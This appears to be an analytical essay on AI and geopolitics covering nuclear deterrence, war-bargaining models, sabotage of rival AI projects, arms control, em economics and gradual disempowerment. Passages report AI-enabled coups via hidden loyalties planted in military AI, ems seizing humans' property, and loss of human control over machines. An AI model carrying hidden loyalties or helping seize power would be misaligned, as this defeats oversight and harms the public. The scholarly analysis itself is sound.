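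Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An AI system might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. The submarines' owner could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

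Almost perfect detection might not be good enough. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60 percent. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99 percent raises the chance of destroying all ten to 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives, possibly carrying up to 200 warheads. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a new detection method might find every submarine or a clever decoy might fool the attacker about all of them. The attacker couldn't find out which would happen by rehearsing the attack.

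Missile launchers on trucks are probably more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching them. But Rodriguez's summary of the interview also lists cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as nets over roads, dummy vehicles and faster launchers.

Hacking the command network would avoid the search, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a state can separate its nuclear command system completely from outside networks. The paper concludes that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and intervened. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built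 a system to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of these obstacles are economic. He compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the leader could afford to stop every missile its rival could afford to build.

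With costs that low, the leader might fill low orbits with radar satellites, follow submarines with autonomous underwater drones, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in space. It could also build more accurate missiles that need smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike with these missiles could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, making leaders less reluctant to order one.

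His interceptor example depends on a hundredfold fall in cost, but he defends a forecast of a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. At equal prices, a leader with a much larger economy could still win a building race, but much less easily.

Even the tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies that spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and about 21 percent on administration. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require eliminating about 70 to 80 percent of what the companies spend on building and launching rockets. Pimpale notes that this spending also covers a lot of office work, and that suppliers charge over $100,000 for some satellite parts whose components cost a few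 thousand dollars. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but a tenfold saving without better robots would require AI to replace nearly everyone who doesn't physically handle the hardware.

The follower also has cheaper options than building another missile. If a dummy launcher costs much less than the satellites and weapons needed to deal with it, the follower may keep its deterrent despite being far behind in AI. Pimpale's cost comparison is useful, but it has to include decoys, jamming and attacks on satellites.

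### How much warning the follower gets

Winter-Levy says the important comparison is between how fast the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. During parts of the Cold War, American forces tracked Soviet submarines well because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union adapted slowly, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. A fast AI transition could give the leader a larger advantage before its rivals had time to respond.

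If the leader began launching thousands of satellites or installing a vast network of underwater sensors, a rival would notice and could start building countermeasures before the leader finished. The rival might not notice a sudden improvement in the AI that analyses data the leader already collects. Such an improvement is the more worrying route to a surprise attack, because the leader could go from uncertain to good tracking without building anything new.

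Even then, a president would have to decide whether to trust the machine's output. Lalwani imagines an official announcing that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads in an attack nobody had tested. Testing, planning and political approval could each take longer than the technical breakthrough, and the leading country might have lost its advantage by the time it was ready to act.

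How much of a rival's arsenal an attack must destroy is partly a political choice. Most academic deterrence theorists think destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage. Rodriguez suggests that a country might decide very differently if it faced five surviving weapons instead of 300. A leading country willing to lose a few cities could threaten rivals with much less than perfect technology, if the rivals believed it was willing.

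The case for deterrence is stronger in a gradual transition, when followers have years to hide and protect their weapons, than in an abrupt one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear arsenal only gives a lagging state time to strengthen its deterrent, and that without comparable AI it won't be able to do so fast enough. But an arsenal that holds off the leader for a year could save a country whose own transition is only six months away, though it would be of little use to one that will never catch up.

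Trying to preserve deterrence could also be dangerous. A government that fears losing its command network may let junior officers launch weapons, and one that fears losing its missiles may prepare to fire them on the first warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, can change the risks that countries take with AI and nuclear weapons. A false rumour of a breakthrough in detecting submarines might therefore do some of the same damage as a real one. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear states still have not agreed on rules for applying the principle that a human should remain involved in launch decisions.

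### Firms, governments and factions

Christiano doubted that a firm could keep its gains if governments wanted to seize them, but he conceded that a major state might pull ahead of the others and win a war. It therefore matters whether the leading firm stays independent.

Shulman expected governments to take over a successful firm, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, similarly thought they would eventually dominate AI development. It quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that governments could probably muster more resources than any private company. That argument now looks weaker. In Lawfare's August 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said that even if current trends slowed, AI companies might be spending more on data centres by 2028 than the United States spends on its armed forces. But a government doesn't need to outspend a firm on its own territory, because it can pass a law and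 send officials to take control of the computers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says the firm might escape government intervention if the transition were so abrupt that the government didn't realise what was happening, or if the firm could keep its work secret for long enough. A gradual transition gives the government more time to act, which makes a takeover by a firm less likely, but not necessarily a takeover by a state.

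A small group could also gain a state's power by seizing the state from within, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI could do their jobs without refusing. A president might replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally, or someone at an AI company might build hidden loyalties into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the takeover.

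This weakens Christiano's distinction between firms and states. The head of a company doesn't have to defeat an army if the company's software controls the army's weapons. Kokotajlo similarly told Lawfare that a chief executive with many obedient superintelligences might be able to turn the American government into a puppet.

Nationalisation could prevent a takeover by a company executive but make one by a head of government easier, because it gives the machines to someone who already commands an army. Whether that is safer depends on who can inspect the machines' instructions, and whether courts, legislators and officers can stop the machines from obeying an illegal order. Shulman's loyal copies are both efficient and frightening because the person in charge of them doesn't have to win anyone's cooperation.

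### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

A rival that expects to lose its ability to resist may prefer to fight while it still can. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed a bargaining model to explain how this can happen even when both sides would be better off with peace.

Suppose two states have to divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability p₁ and a war in the second period with probability p₂, and a war costs it c. If it fights now, it can expect to gain

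2p₁ − c

The rising state might offer the entire prize in the first period to keep the peace. But it can't credibly promise to be generous in the second, when it will have no reason to give more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point, p₂ − c. The best possible offer is therefore worth

1 + p₂ − c

No deal can hold if 2p₁ − p₂ is greater than 1. The table gives three examples in which the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now and war reduces its payoff by 0.2.

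| Chance of winning later (p₂) | Value of fighting now | Best possible offer | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Only just |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Yes |

In the first row, the declining state attacks even though the rising state is willing to give up everything it has today. A rapid shift in power and a promise that the rising state will have no reason to keep are enough to cause this war, even if neither side hates or misunderstands the other. Hanson was right that people can also talk themselves into a war.

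A period is the time between one chance to bargain and the next, so the speed of the change matters. If one government's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 in a few months, the two governments may have no opportunity to renegotiate while it is falling. If it falls to 0.6 first, they can make a temporary deal and bargain again later.

But a slower decline isn't always safe. If the prize lasts for n more periods after the first, a deal fails when p₁ + n(p₁ − p₂) is greater than 1. With one more period, a state at 0.7 has to expect a fall of more than 0.3 before it attacks. With four more, a fall of just over 0.075 is enough, so a drop to 0.6 would also cause a war. The longer the winner expects to keep its gains, the more a small loss of power is worth fighting over. A leader that talks about permanent dominance therefore gives its rivals another reason to attack early.

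The cost of war cancels out of the condition because the declining state would bear the same cost if it fought later. This no longer holds when war is very costly, as a nuclear war would be, because the declining state can't receive less than nothing. Suppose c is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.1. The state would gain nothing by fighting in the second period, so it could no longer threaten war and may receive nothing. Fighting now is worth 0.9 to it, but the rising state can offer it 1 immediately, so there is no war. If the leader's nuclear weapons make an attack this costly, they protect it during its rise, and the follower could still end up under its control without a war.

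The model also assumes that everyone knows the odds. But a government might attack because it overestimated its rival's AI, or fail to act because it didn't know about a secret advance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The bargaining model implies that the ambiguous period could be especially dangerous if governments expected a large, irreversible shift to follow.

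### Threatening sabotage

A follower might be able to stop the leader without going to war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by secretly damaging a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres.

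In the bargaining model, sabotage can prevent an attack by limiting the fall in p₂. A follower at 0.7 attacks if it expects to fall to 0.1, but a deal is possible if it can slow the leader enough to stay at 0.5. The leader also has less reason to begin a reckless project if it expects to lose it to sabotage.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research improves a little every week. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less to go on. Its government might bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake, or wait too long for clearer evidence.

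Pimpale points out that sabotage has to come early, because once the leader has trained a capable enough system, damaging the next training run won't take that system away. But an early attack is harder to justify, because the leader can plausibly say it is only building a commercial product. He also thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars. A threat of such an attack may be hard to believe, especially when the target has nuclear weapons.

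A threat of milder sabotage is more believable, but the sabotage is less reliable. Damaging a training run delays the leader, and the follower gains if it uses the delay to catch up. If the leader is a year ahead and each successful attack delays it by a month, the follower would need twelve to draw level. It might instead settle for keeping enough power to make a bargain possible.

### Forming a coalition

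Followers can also join together. They could pool their chips and share research, so that the leader has to outpace the whole group. They could also jointly withhold any supplies that the leader can't yet replace.

Members of a coalition formed to restrain a leader would have to trust one another not to hold anything back. Yudkowsky described a group of projects that publish their improvements so that nobody pulls ahead. If one project secretly keeps a technique that runs ems (emulated human brains) at ten times everyone else's speed, it benefits from all the shared work as well as its own secret. The coalition might therefore produce a new leader.

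Shared suppliers and joint laboratories could reduce this danger, since no member could easily leave with the whole project. But more people would then be able to leak its methods to an outsider. That risk may be acceptable if the coalition's purpose is to prevent anyone from dominating, but a coalition trying to dominate everyone else would have a stronger reason to keep its secrets.

### Agreements to slow down

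James Miller described the problem in 2008 as a prisoner's dilemma. The American and Chinese armed forces might both prefer slow and careful development, but each might do better by taking risks, whatever the other did. He hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to race and the Americans could be careful. He doubted this would happen, given China's rapid growth.

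*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) compared the regulation of machine intelligence with the history of nuclear weapons. Some people had argued that regulation would fail because developers in other jurisdictions would continue regardless. In a 2011 summary of a later paper, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Existing nuclear powers can usually deter a new one, but a state that begins an intelligence explosion might put all the others at risk, by dominating them or through an accident.

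The state that came first would get most of the benefit of rushing, but everyone would bear the risk of an accident. Running millions of copies of an AI at high speed would accelerate research, but people couldn't check what they were doing in any detail. States that were optimistic or careless about the danger would therefore tend to take the lead. In Shulman and Armstrong's model, the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, how unpredictable their progress is, how much faster they can go by accepting danger, and how strongly they prefer a safe result.

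Verification is difficult because AI research doesn't need rare radioactive materials. Shulman and Armstrong expected inspectors to need access to scientists and computers throughout a country's territory. The best AI models now require large data centres, which are easier to find than a small group of programmers, but more efficient methods could make a secret project smaller. Inspectors would also need to know what the computers were doing, because the same chips can run a shopping website or train an AI for military planning.

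Inspection can help a rival. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring an agreement may reveal so many vulnerabilities that the deal isn't worthwhile. For AI, an inspector might learn how the leader trains its models and take that knowledge home, which would narrow the lead.

Cheating would also be harder to punish than under most treaties. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that builds an illegal missile, but a country that secretly completes an intelligence explosion may become strong enough to ignore sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems could help, either by making verification easier or by giving one power enough advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone. The second approach would require the others to trust the enforcer. In 2008 Shulman had said that avoiding an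 unstable race required either trust in the leading developer's motives or treaties backed by inspection, and that he preferred treaties.

Pimpale doubts that a leader would accept a treaty from which only the follower gained, but in the bargaining model the leader has one reason to accept. In the first row of the table, if war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.2, an attack by the declining state would leave the rising state with an expected 0.4. If the rising state could bind itself so that p₂ fell only to 0.5, it could secure peace by giving the declining state 1.2 over the two periods. It would keep 0.8, so limiting its own power would leave it better off. But the leader has to believe that the other state might attack, and a leader well protected by nuclear weapons may not.

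The danger of an accident gives the leader a separate reason, since its own scientists and citizens would be among the victims. This reason applies however strong the leader's rivals are, but only if the leader takes the danger seriously, and governments with the same evidence can disagree about that.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larson and others, describes what a deal between the United States and China might accomplish. It assumes that companies racing at full speed would build superintelligence by 2030. In the scenario, the two countries agree to slow down and make their AI research highly transparent to each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was a recommendation rather than a prediction. He listed losing control of the machines first among his concerns, ahead of a concentration of power and a third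 world war.

He also regretted that little serious regulation happens in the scenario before the international deal. He now thinks the United States should probably start with domestic regulation. A country that already inspects its own laboratories can show a rival how the inspections work and has less to change when it signs an agreement, though opponents of domestic rules often say that China must act first. Kokotajlo was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to have the power to slow AI development and coordinate with each other, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

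Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. A dialogue could help each side judge how far ahead the other is and make either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It doesn't limit how fast either country can develop AI, or let either one check what is running in the other's data centres.

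## One dominant group compared with many competitors at subsistence

If no country or firm gains control over the others, and no treaty limits what they build, many independent owners will go on making machine workers. Hanson has argued since 1994 that wages would then fall until most workers earned little more than the cost of their computers and electricity. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who thought human populations would grow until most people had barely enough to live on. Hanson's argument was about ems, but most of it applies to any machine that can do a person's job and costs little to copy.

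### Why wages would fall

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined a contract lawyer who has become an em and doesn't mind whether she has copies. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks it would find its life worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The copy could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept for a copy, she'll agree to another one. Each new copy competes with other lawyers and pushes the wage down. The copying stops only when the wage reaches her minimum.

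Wages would fall to subsistence even if most ems refused to copy themselves. Among lawyers, a few willing ems would be enough, as long as there were enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages up. A large fraction of all lawyers would end up as copies of the one who accepted the lowest wage. Wages in other professions would fall too, because if plumbers still earned well, an em could borrow the money to learn plumbing and buy its computer.

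Human workers have escaped subsistence for the last few centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Copied ems need no childhood or training, so their number could grow as fast as factories made computers for them.

Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence. Hanson thought this reluctance wouldn't keep wages up for long, because ems who refused low wages would make few copies and those who accepted them would make many. Lenders would speed up this change by looking for people who valued life even when it was hard. But he didn't expect ems to become as poor as possible, because an em that copied itself recklessly would run out of money. The families that lasted would be those that earned the best long-run return on each copy.

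In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once firms had scanned about 1,000 people who could compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust the emulated minds (ems). This is a loose kind of subsistence, because an em at the top of that range would spend only about a quarter of its pay on staying alive.

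Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib, objected that Malthus had relied on sexual desire to keep populations growing. People with birth control often choose small families, and Woolsey couldn't see why anyone would want as many ems as possible. But the number of ems can keep growing without anyone wanting that, because investors will pay for another em whenever it will earn more than it costs, until no profit is left. The objection is stronger if governments can forbid the extra copies. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks the surveillance it would need is hard to manage.

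### When running costs halve every year

After Hanson's talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), an audience member asked what would happen if the cost of running an em halved every year. Hanson replied that the cost might fall even faster, since computers may improve as more of them are made and used, and a fast-growing economy would make a great many.

Suppose the first em lawyers each cost $100,000 a year to run, which is as much as human lawyers earn. Competition keeps the wage equal to the running cost, and each time the wage halves, customers hire three times as many lawyers.

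| Year | Running cost and wage | Lawyers employed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 | $50,000 | 300,000 | $15 billion |
| 2 | $25,000 | 900,000 | $22.5 billion |
| 3 | $12,500 | 2.7 million | About $34 billion |
| 5 | $3,125 | About 24 million | About $76 billion |

By year three, the wage is too low for a human lawyer who needs $15,000 a year for food and rent, but the ems can live on it because their living costs have fallen just as far. After five years, their pay has dropped by 97 percent, and a year's pay still exactly covers a year's living costs.

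Total pay rises more than sevenfold because the number of lawyers grows faster than the wage falls. If halving the wage had less than doubled the number of lawyers, total pay would have shrunk. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do now, but ems at subsistence would spend nearly all their wages on computers, energy, cooling and buildings. People who own land, power stations and chip factories would have millions of new customers.

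Whether ordinary savers could live on their investments depends on how fast the economy grows. If output doubles every month, as Hanson assumes, a $100,000 fund that grows in step with the economy is worth about $410 million after a year. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a June 2016 review of the book for Econlib that he would be amazed if ems doubled the world's growth rate. If growth doubled from 3 to 6 percent a year, the same fund would be worth only about $134,000 after five years, when a lawyer in the example would earn $3,125. Slow growth would therefore be much worse for people with modest savings, unless wages also fell more slowly. They might, because a slower economy would take longer to build computers for all the copies.

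People with no investments would gain nothing from either rate of growth unless someone gave them a share. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people should be able to sell part of their future wages and buy shares with the money. If voters demanded more, he thought politicians should tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and pay the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose.

### A few families in a few cities

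An economy in which nearly every worker earns the same low wage can still be extremely unequal. In his 2012 talk, Hanson guessed that most ems might be copies of about 300 people, or one in every 23 million people then alive. In the 2016 book, he expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

The earliest clans might keep their advantage. If scanning was expensive, or computers were already cheap, Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen ems could fill almost every job, because employers would know what these ems could do and later ems would have less experience. A hardware overhang would therefore concentrate the gains in fewer clans. This was one reason he wanted ems sooner, before computers got much cheaper.

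Wealth would be less equal than wages. The richest person in 2012 owned about 0.02 percent of the world's wealth, and Hanson projected that the richest person in an em economy would own about 3 percent. Today people can build a fortune only until they die, and their children rarely do as well, but an em could keep accumulating wealth indefinitely, as firms do. The projection is only a rough guide because it comes from what Hanson called "some simple stats". Even if it is right, everyone else would still own about 97 percent, so the richest person would be far from ruling the world.

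Ems would also differ in speed. A rich em could afford enough computing power to think a thousand times as fast as a poor one. The fast ems would mostly be managers, and they would have had more subjective years to gain experience.

Most ems would live in a few very large cities. Traffic limits the size of human cities, but ems could meet in virtual reality without travelling, so the speed of light would limit the size of theirs instead. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em running a thousand times as fast takes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which a signal can travel about 15 kilometres and back. To talk without noticeable delays, ems at that speed would have to run on computers within 15 kilometres of each other. A country with one of these cities could tax much of the world's workforce or cut off its electricity, so a few governments could hold a great deal of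 power over an economy full of competing firms.

Redistribution would also be awkward. Suppose one clan has a million members and $1 billion, and another has one member and $10 million. The first clan is a hundred times as rich, but each of its members has only $1,000. A tax on rich clans would take money from these poor people and might give it to the multimillionaire.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan thought Hanson was wrong about what ems would be like. Hanson fills in much of his picture by assuming that ems will behave as people usually do in similar situations, but he also says employers will choose a tiny, unusual group of people to copy. Caplan expected employers to choose humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve without complaint. In that case, most of what we know about ordinary people would be a poor guide to ems.

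Caplan also thought Hanson was too optimistic about how employers would treat them. Hanson had argued that modern employers almost never use pain to motivate skilled workers, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, but that Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. In a reply that Caplan quoted in a second Econlib post, Hanson said that slaves haven't generally been very productive, and that threats of pain seem useful only for routine and physical work.

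Caplan's best answer was that the owner of an em could know much more about what it can do than the owner of a human slave, because most ems would descend from a small number of people whose abilities were familiar. An owner without that knowledge will often punish someone who is already working as hard as possible. Hanson points out in the book that enslaving ems would save little on wages, since a free em would already work for little more than its running cost. But owners might still be tempted to frighten ems into working harder. How employers treated ems would then depend heavily on whether the law let ems quit.

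Hanson hoped humans would be like today's retirees. We don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Caplan replied that ems would live through thousands of years for every human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, the chance of it happening within one human year would be about 40 percent.

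This figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson considers typical, a human year contains a thousand subjective years, or forty generations of 25 years each, and the chance is about 18 percent, which is still alarming. The calculation also depends on each generation making a fresh decision, whereas a legal system that had lasted forty generations might be harder to overturn than a new one. Hanson answered that he was offering only a reasonable hope, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era, which he expected to last a year or two. Caplan himself didn't expect a revolt, because he thought employers would select docile ems.

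### What competition might destroy

Bostrom was more pessimistic about this kind of multipolar world. According to *Superintelligence 18*, another of Katja Grace's reading-group posts on his 2014 book, he thought most humans might live on tiny savings, surrounded by medicines and machines they couldn't afford. Grace doubted this, and thought people would do well if they owned some capital, didn't have too much of it stolen and didn't have too many children.

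The lives of the machines might matter more, since there would be so many of them. Bostrom noted that it would often be convenient to copy an em for one task and then turn the copy off. Hanson expects such short-lived copies to do most em work, and thinks ems would see a copy's end as something they had chosen not to remember. People who regarded shutting down a copy as a death would find this economy horrifying even if every copy was cheerful.

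Competition could also change what the surviving minds are like. Suppose one em spends a tenth of its time on music and friendship, and an otherwise identical em spends all of its time working. The second gets 11 percent more work out of the same computer. When wages are close to running costs, that advantage can decide which of them can afford another copy. Bostrom worried that if consciousness didn't help a mind earn wages, unconscious minds might eventually replace conscious ones, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

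Some pleasures might survive because they make minds work better. Hanson said in the discussion that ems could be poor and still have luxurious surroundings, as long as these didn't distract them from work. Virtual luxury would cost very little. We also don't know whether consciousness could be removed from a capable mind, or whether removing it would save anything. Bostrom's worst case is therefore speculative, but the argument for subsistence wages leads fairly directly to the weaker claim that competition would remove anything unprotected that reduces output.

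In a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, Bostrom argued that uncontrolled competition could eliminate everything people value while still producing complex and intelligent life. He thought only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this under some conditions. A singleton is the main candidate to carry out such a policy.

A competitive world might also become a singleton without anyone planning it, which Bostrom discussed in the same chapter of his 2014 book. This could happen through a second transition. Hanson expects the em era to end when researchers can redesign minds or build equally good AI without copying a brain. Even if no group was far enough ahead to dominate when ems arrived, one might be when this better AI arrives. By then, fast growth could make even a short lead much more valuable.

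### Could a cartel of copies keep wages up?

In the 2008 debate, Shulman questioned whether a leader would let the competition start. A project with a large enough advantage could stop anyone else from making ems, or copies loyal to each other could act as a cartel and limit their own numbers.

Hanson had allowed for a small version of this in 1994. Training an em for a new profession might be expensive, and its family would want to charge enough to recover the cost, as a software company does. To keep the price up, the family might decide centrally how many copies to make.

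Suppose a single family supplies all the lawyers in the earlier example. In year five it could make about 8 million copies instead of 24 million. The wage would then be $6,250, twice the running cost, and the family would have about $25 billion a year to spare. The higher wage would help the ems but not the human lawyers, who still couldn't live on it.

Each copy would have a reason to cheat, because one that secretly copied itself would own a worker that earned twice what it cost to run. If enough copies did this, the wage would fall back to $3,125. A second family that could do the same work at the same cost could also undercut the first by charging $6,000 and take all the customers. A cartel that kept wages up across the economy would have to include nearly every family that was good at anything, along with anyone who might scan a new person.

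Hanson has doubted that copies would stay so united. He told Shulman that even twins fight. In 1994 he thought some families of copies would be very loyal while others fought constantly, and that an em with a million copies would try even harder to be different from them. *The Age of Em* is more optimistic about unity within a clan. It predicts that ems will trust their clans more than we trust identical twins, partly because clans will avoid putting members in positions where they argue or compete. But it expects politics between clans to consist of shifting coalitions, which are a poor basis for a permanent worldwide agreement on prices.

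Shulman's first possibility seems more plausible than a voluntary cartel, because a project that can stop everyone else from making ems doesn't need a thousand clans to agree. But to stop people in every country, the project would need something close to world control, so it could prevent competition at subsistence only by becoming the dominant group.

### The two outcomes compared

| | One dominant group | Many competitors at subsistence |
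|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Whoever controls the group | Many owners, clans and governments, each limited by the others |
| Living standards | Whatever the ruler allows | Low wages for workers, possibly great wealth for owners |
| A ruler's mistake | Harms everyone | Harms one country or firm, unless the damage spreads |
| Room for correction | Depends on the ruler | Good for local mistakes, poor for problems that competition causes |
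| Permanence | Could last as long as the ruler can suppress rivals | Lasts until someone wins or the competitors agree to limits |

A dominant group wouldn't have to match anyone else's costs. It could limit copying, pay its workers well and leave them time for music. It could also give everyone else nothing, and they would have no rival group to turn to. Living standards in a competitive world are easier to predict because they depend less on one ruler's character. A person who owned shares would probably prefer competition to an unknown ruler, but an em that faced a short life of almost constant work might not.

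Whether many governments are safer than one depends on how far the damage from a mistake spreads. Suppose the world has 100 governments and each has an independent 5 percent chance of making a terrible mistake. If a mistake ruins only the country that makes it, having many governments is safer, because about five countries suffer, whereas a single world government has a 5 percent chance of ruining everybody. But if any one mistake can ruin the whole world, as the release of an engineered virus might, having many governments is much more dangerous, because there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of them will make it.

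Competitors can also correct a rival's bad policy by showing that another works better. They are much worse at correcting a practice that harms everyone but benefits whoever adopts it. If all firms would rather let their ems rest, but the first to do so would go bankrupt, no firm can fix the problem alone, even though each can see it. A singleton could fix it with one law, but would be less likely than competitors to correct a mistake that its ruler refused to admit.

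The possibility that a singleton would be permanent seems to be a reason to start with competition. A competitive world can become a singleton later, by treaty or conquest, but a ruler who can prevent every challenge may never allow competition to return. Machine workers could make such a regime unusually durable, because loyal copies needn't age or retire. But if Bostrom is right, a long period of competition could leave few minds that still cared about what a good singleton would protect.

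### Abrupt competition and gradual domination

An abrupt transition makes a single winner more likely, and a gradual one makes competition at subsistence more likely, but neither pairing is inevitable.

Hanson's 1994 paper describes a sharp transition that ends in competition. If neuroscientists publish the last missing cell model when computers are already cheap, a dozen projects in different countries, all waiting for that model, might have working ems within weeks, and each could run thousands of copies at once. Wages would fall faster than in a gradual transition, but no project would have the technology to itself for months. The same thing could happen if a clear leader chose to sell ems to everyone.

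A gradual transition could also end in a singleton, even if no group was ever far ahead. Suppose ems spread over thirty years, and governments respond to falling wages by agreeing to limit copying. Each suspects that others will run secret ems to gain an advantage, so they create an international agency that can inspect any computer and shut down unapproved ems by force. An agency strong enough to do this could probably also stop any country from challenging it, which would make it a singleton. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* similarly argued that strict limits on reproduction would most likely need a singleton to enforce them. Davidson's coalition, which slowly outgrows the rest of the world, is another gradual route.

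The two outcomes can occur together. Subsistence wages come from competition between workers, so a single world government that allowed unlimited copying would produce them just as a hundred governments would. Several independent powers could also keep wages high by each restricting copying at home, as long as none of them gained enough from lifting its restrictions to do so.

### Losing influence without a winner

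In both outcomes, somebody remains in charge of the machines, whether one ruler or many owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose their influence without any group seizing it, even if AI improves in small steps and each system does what its users ask.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Wages equal about 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can work. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If machines did all of this, governments and firms could ignore people with much less harm to themselves.

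Competition would make this hard to resist. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose to one that didn't, and a government would worry about falling behind other countries. People in general could lose influence even if nobody wanted that to happen.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people lose influence but can keep getting richer. Suppose people account for all spending at first, and their spending grows by 5 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 50 percent. After ten years they spend 63 percent more, but their share of spending has fallen below 3 percent. Most of the economy would then produce things for machines. Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

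The government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that lived on taxes from AI firms and didn't need their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. However, Norway found a great deal of oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it already had strong democratic institutions. That is a reason to strengthen such institutions before machines do most of the work.

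The argument also bears on Caplan's view that human shareholders would be "ultimately in charge" of an em economy. He thought it made no more sense to pity them than to pity the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. Replying to a reader of Caplan's review, Hanson asked how much control stockholders really have over public firms today. A shareholder who can't follow what a company does and relies on the company's machines to explain it may collect dividends for years without being able to change anything. If the machines or their managers stopped paying, the shareholder would need courts and police to enforce the claim, and machines might run those too.

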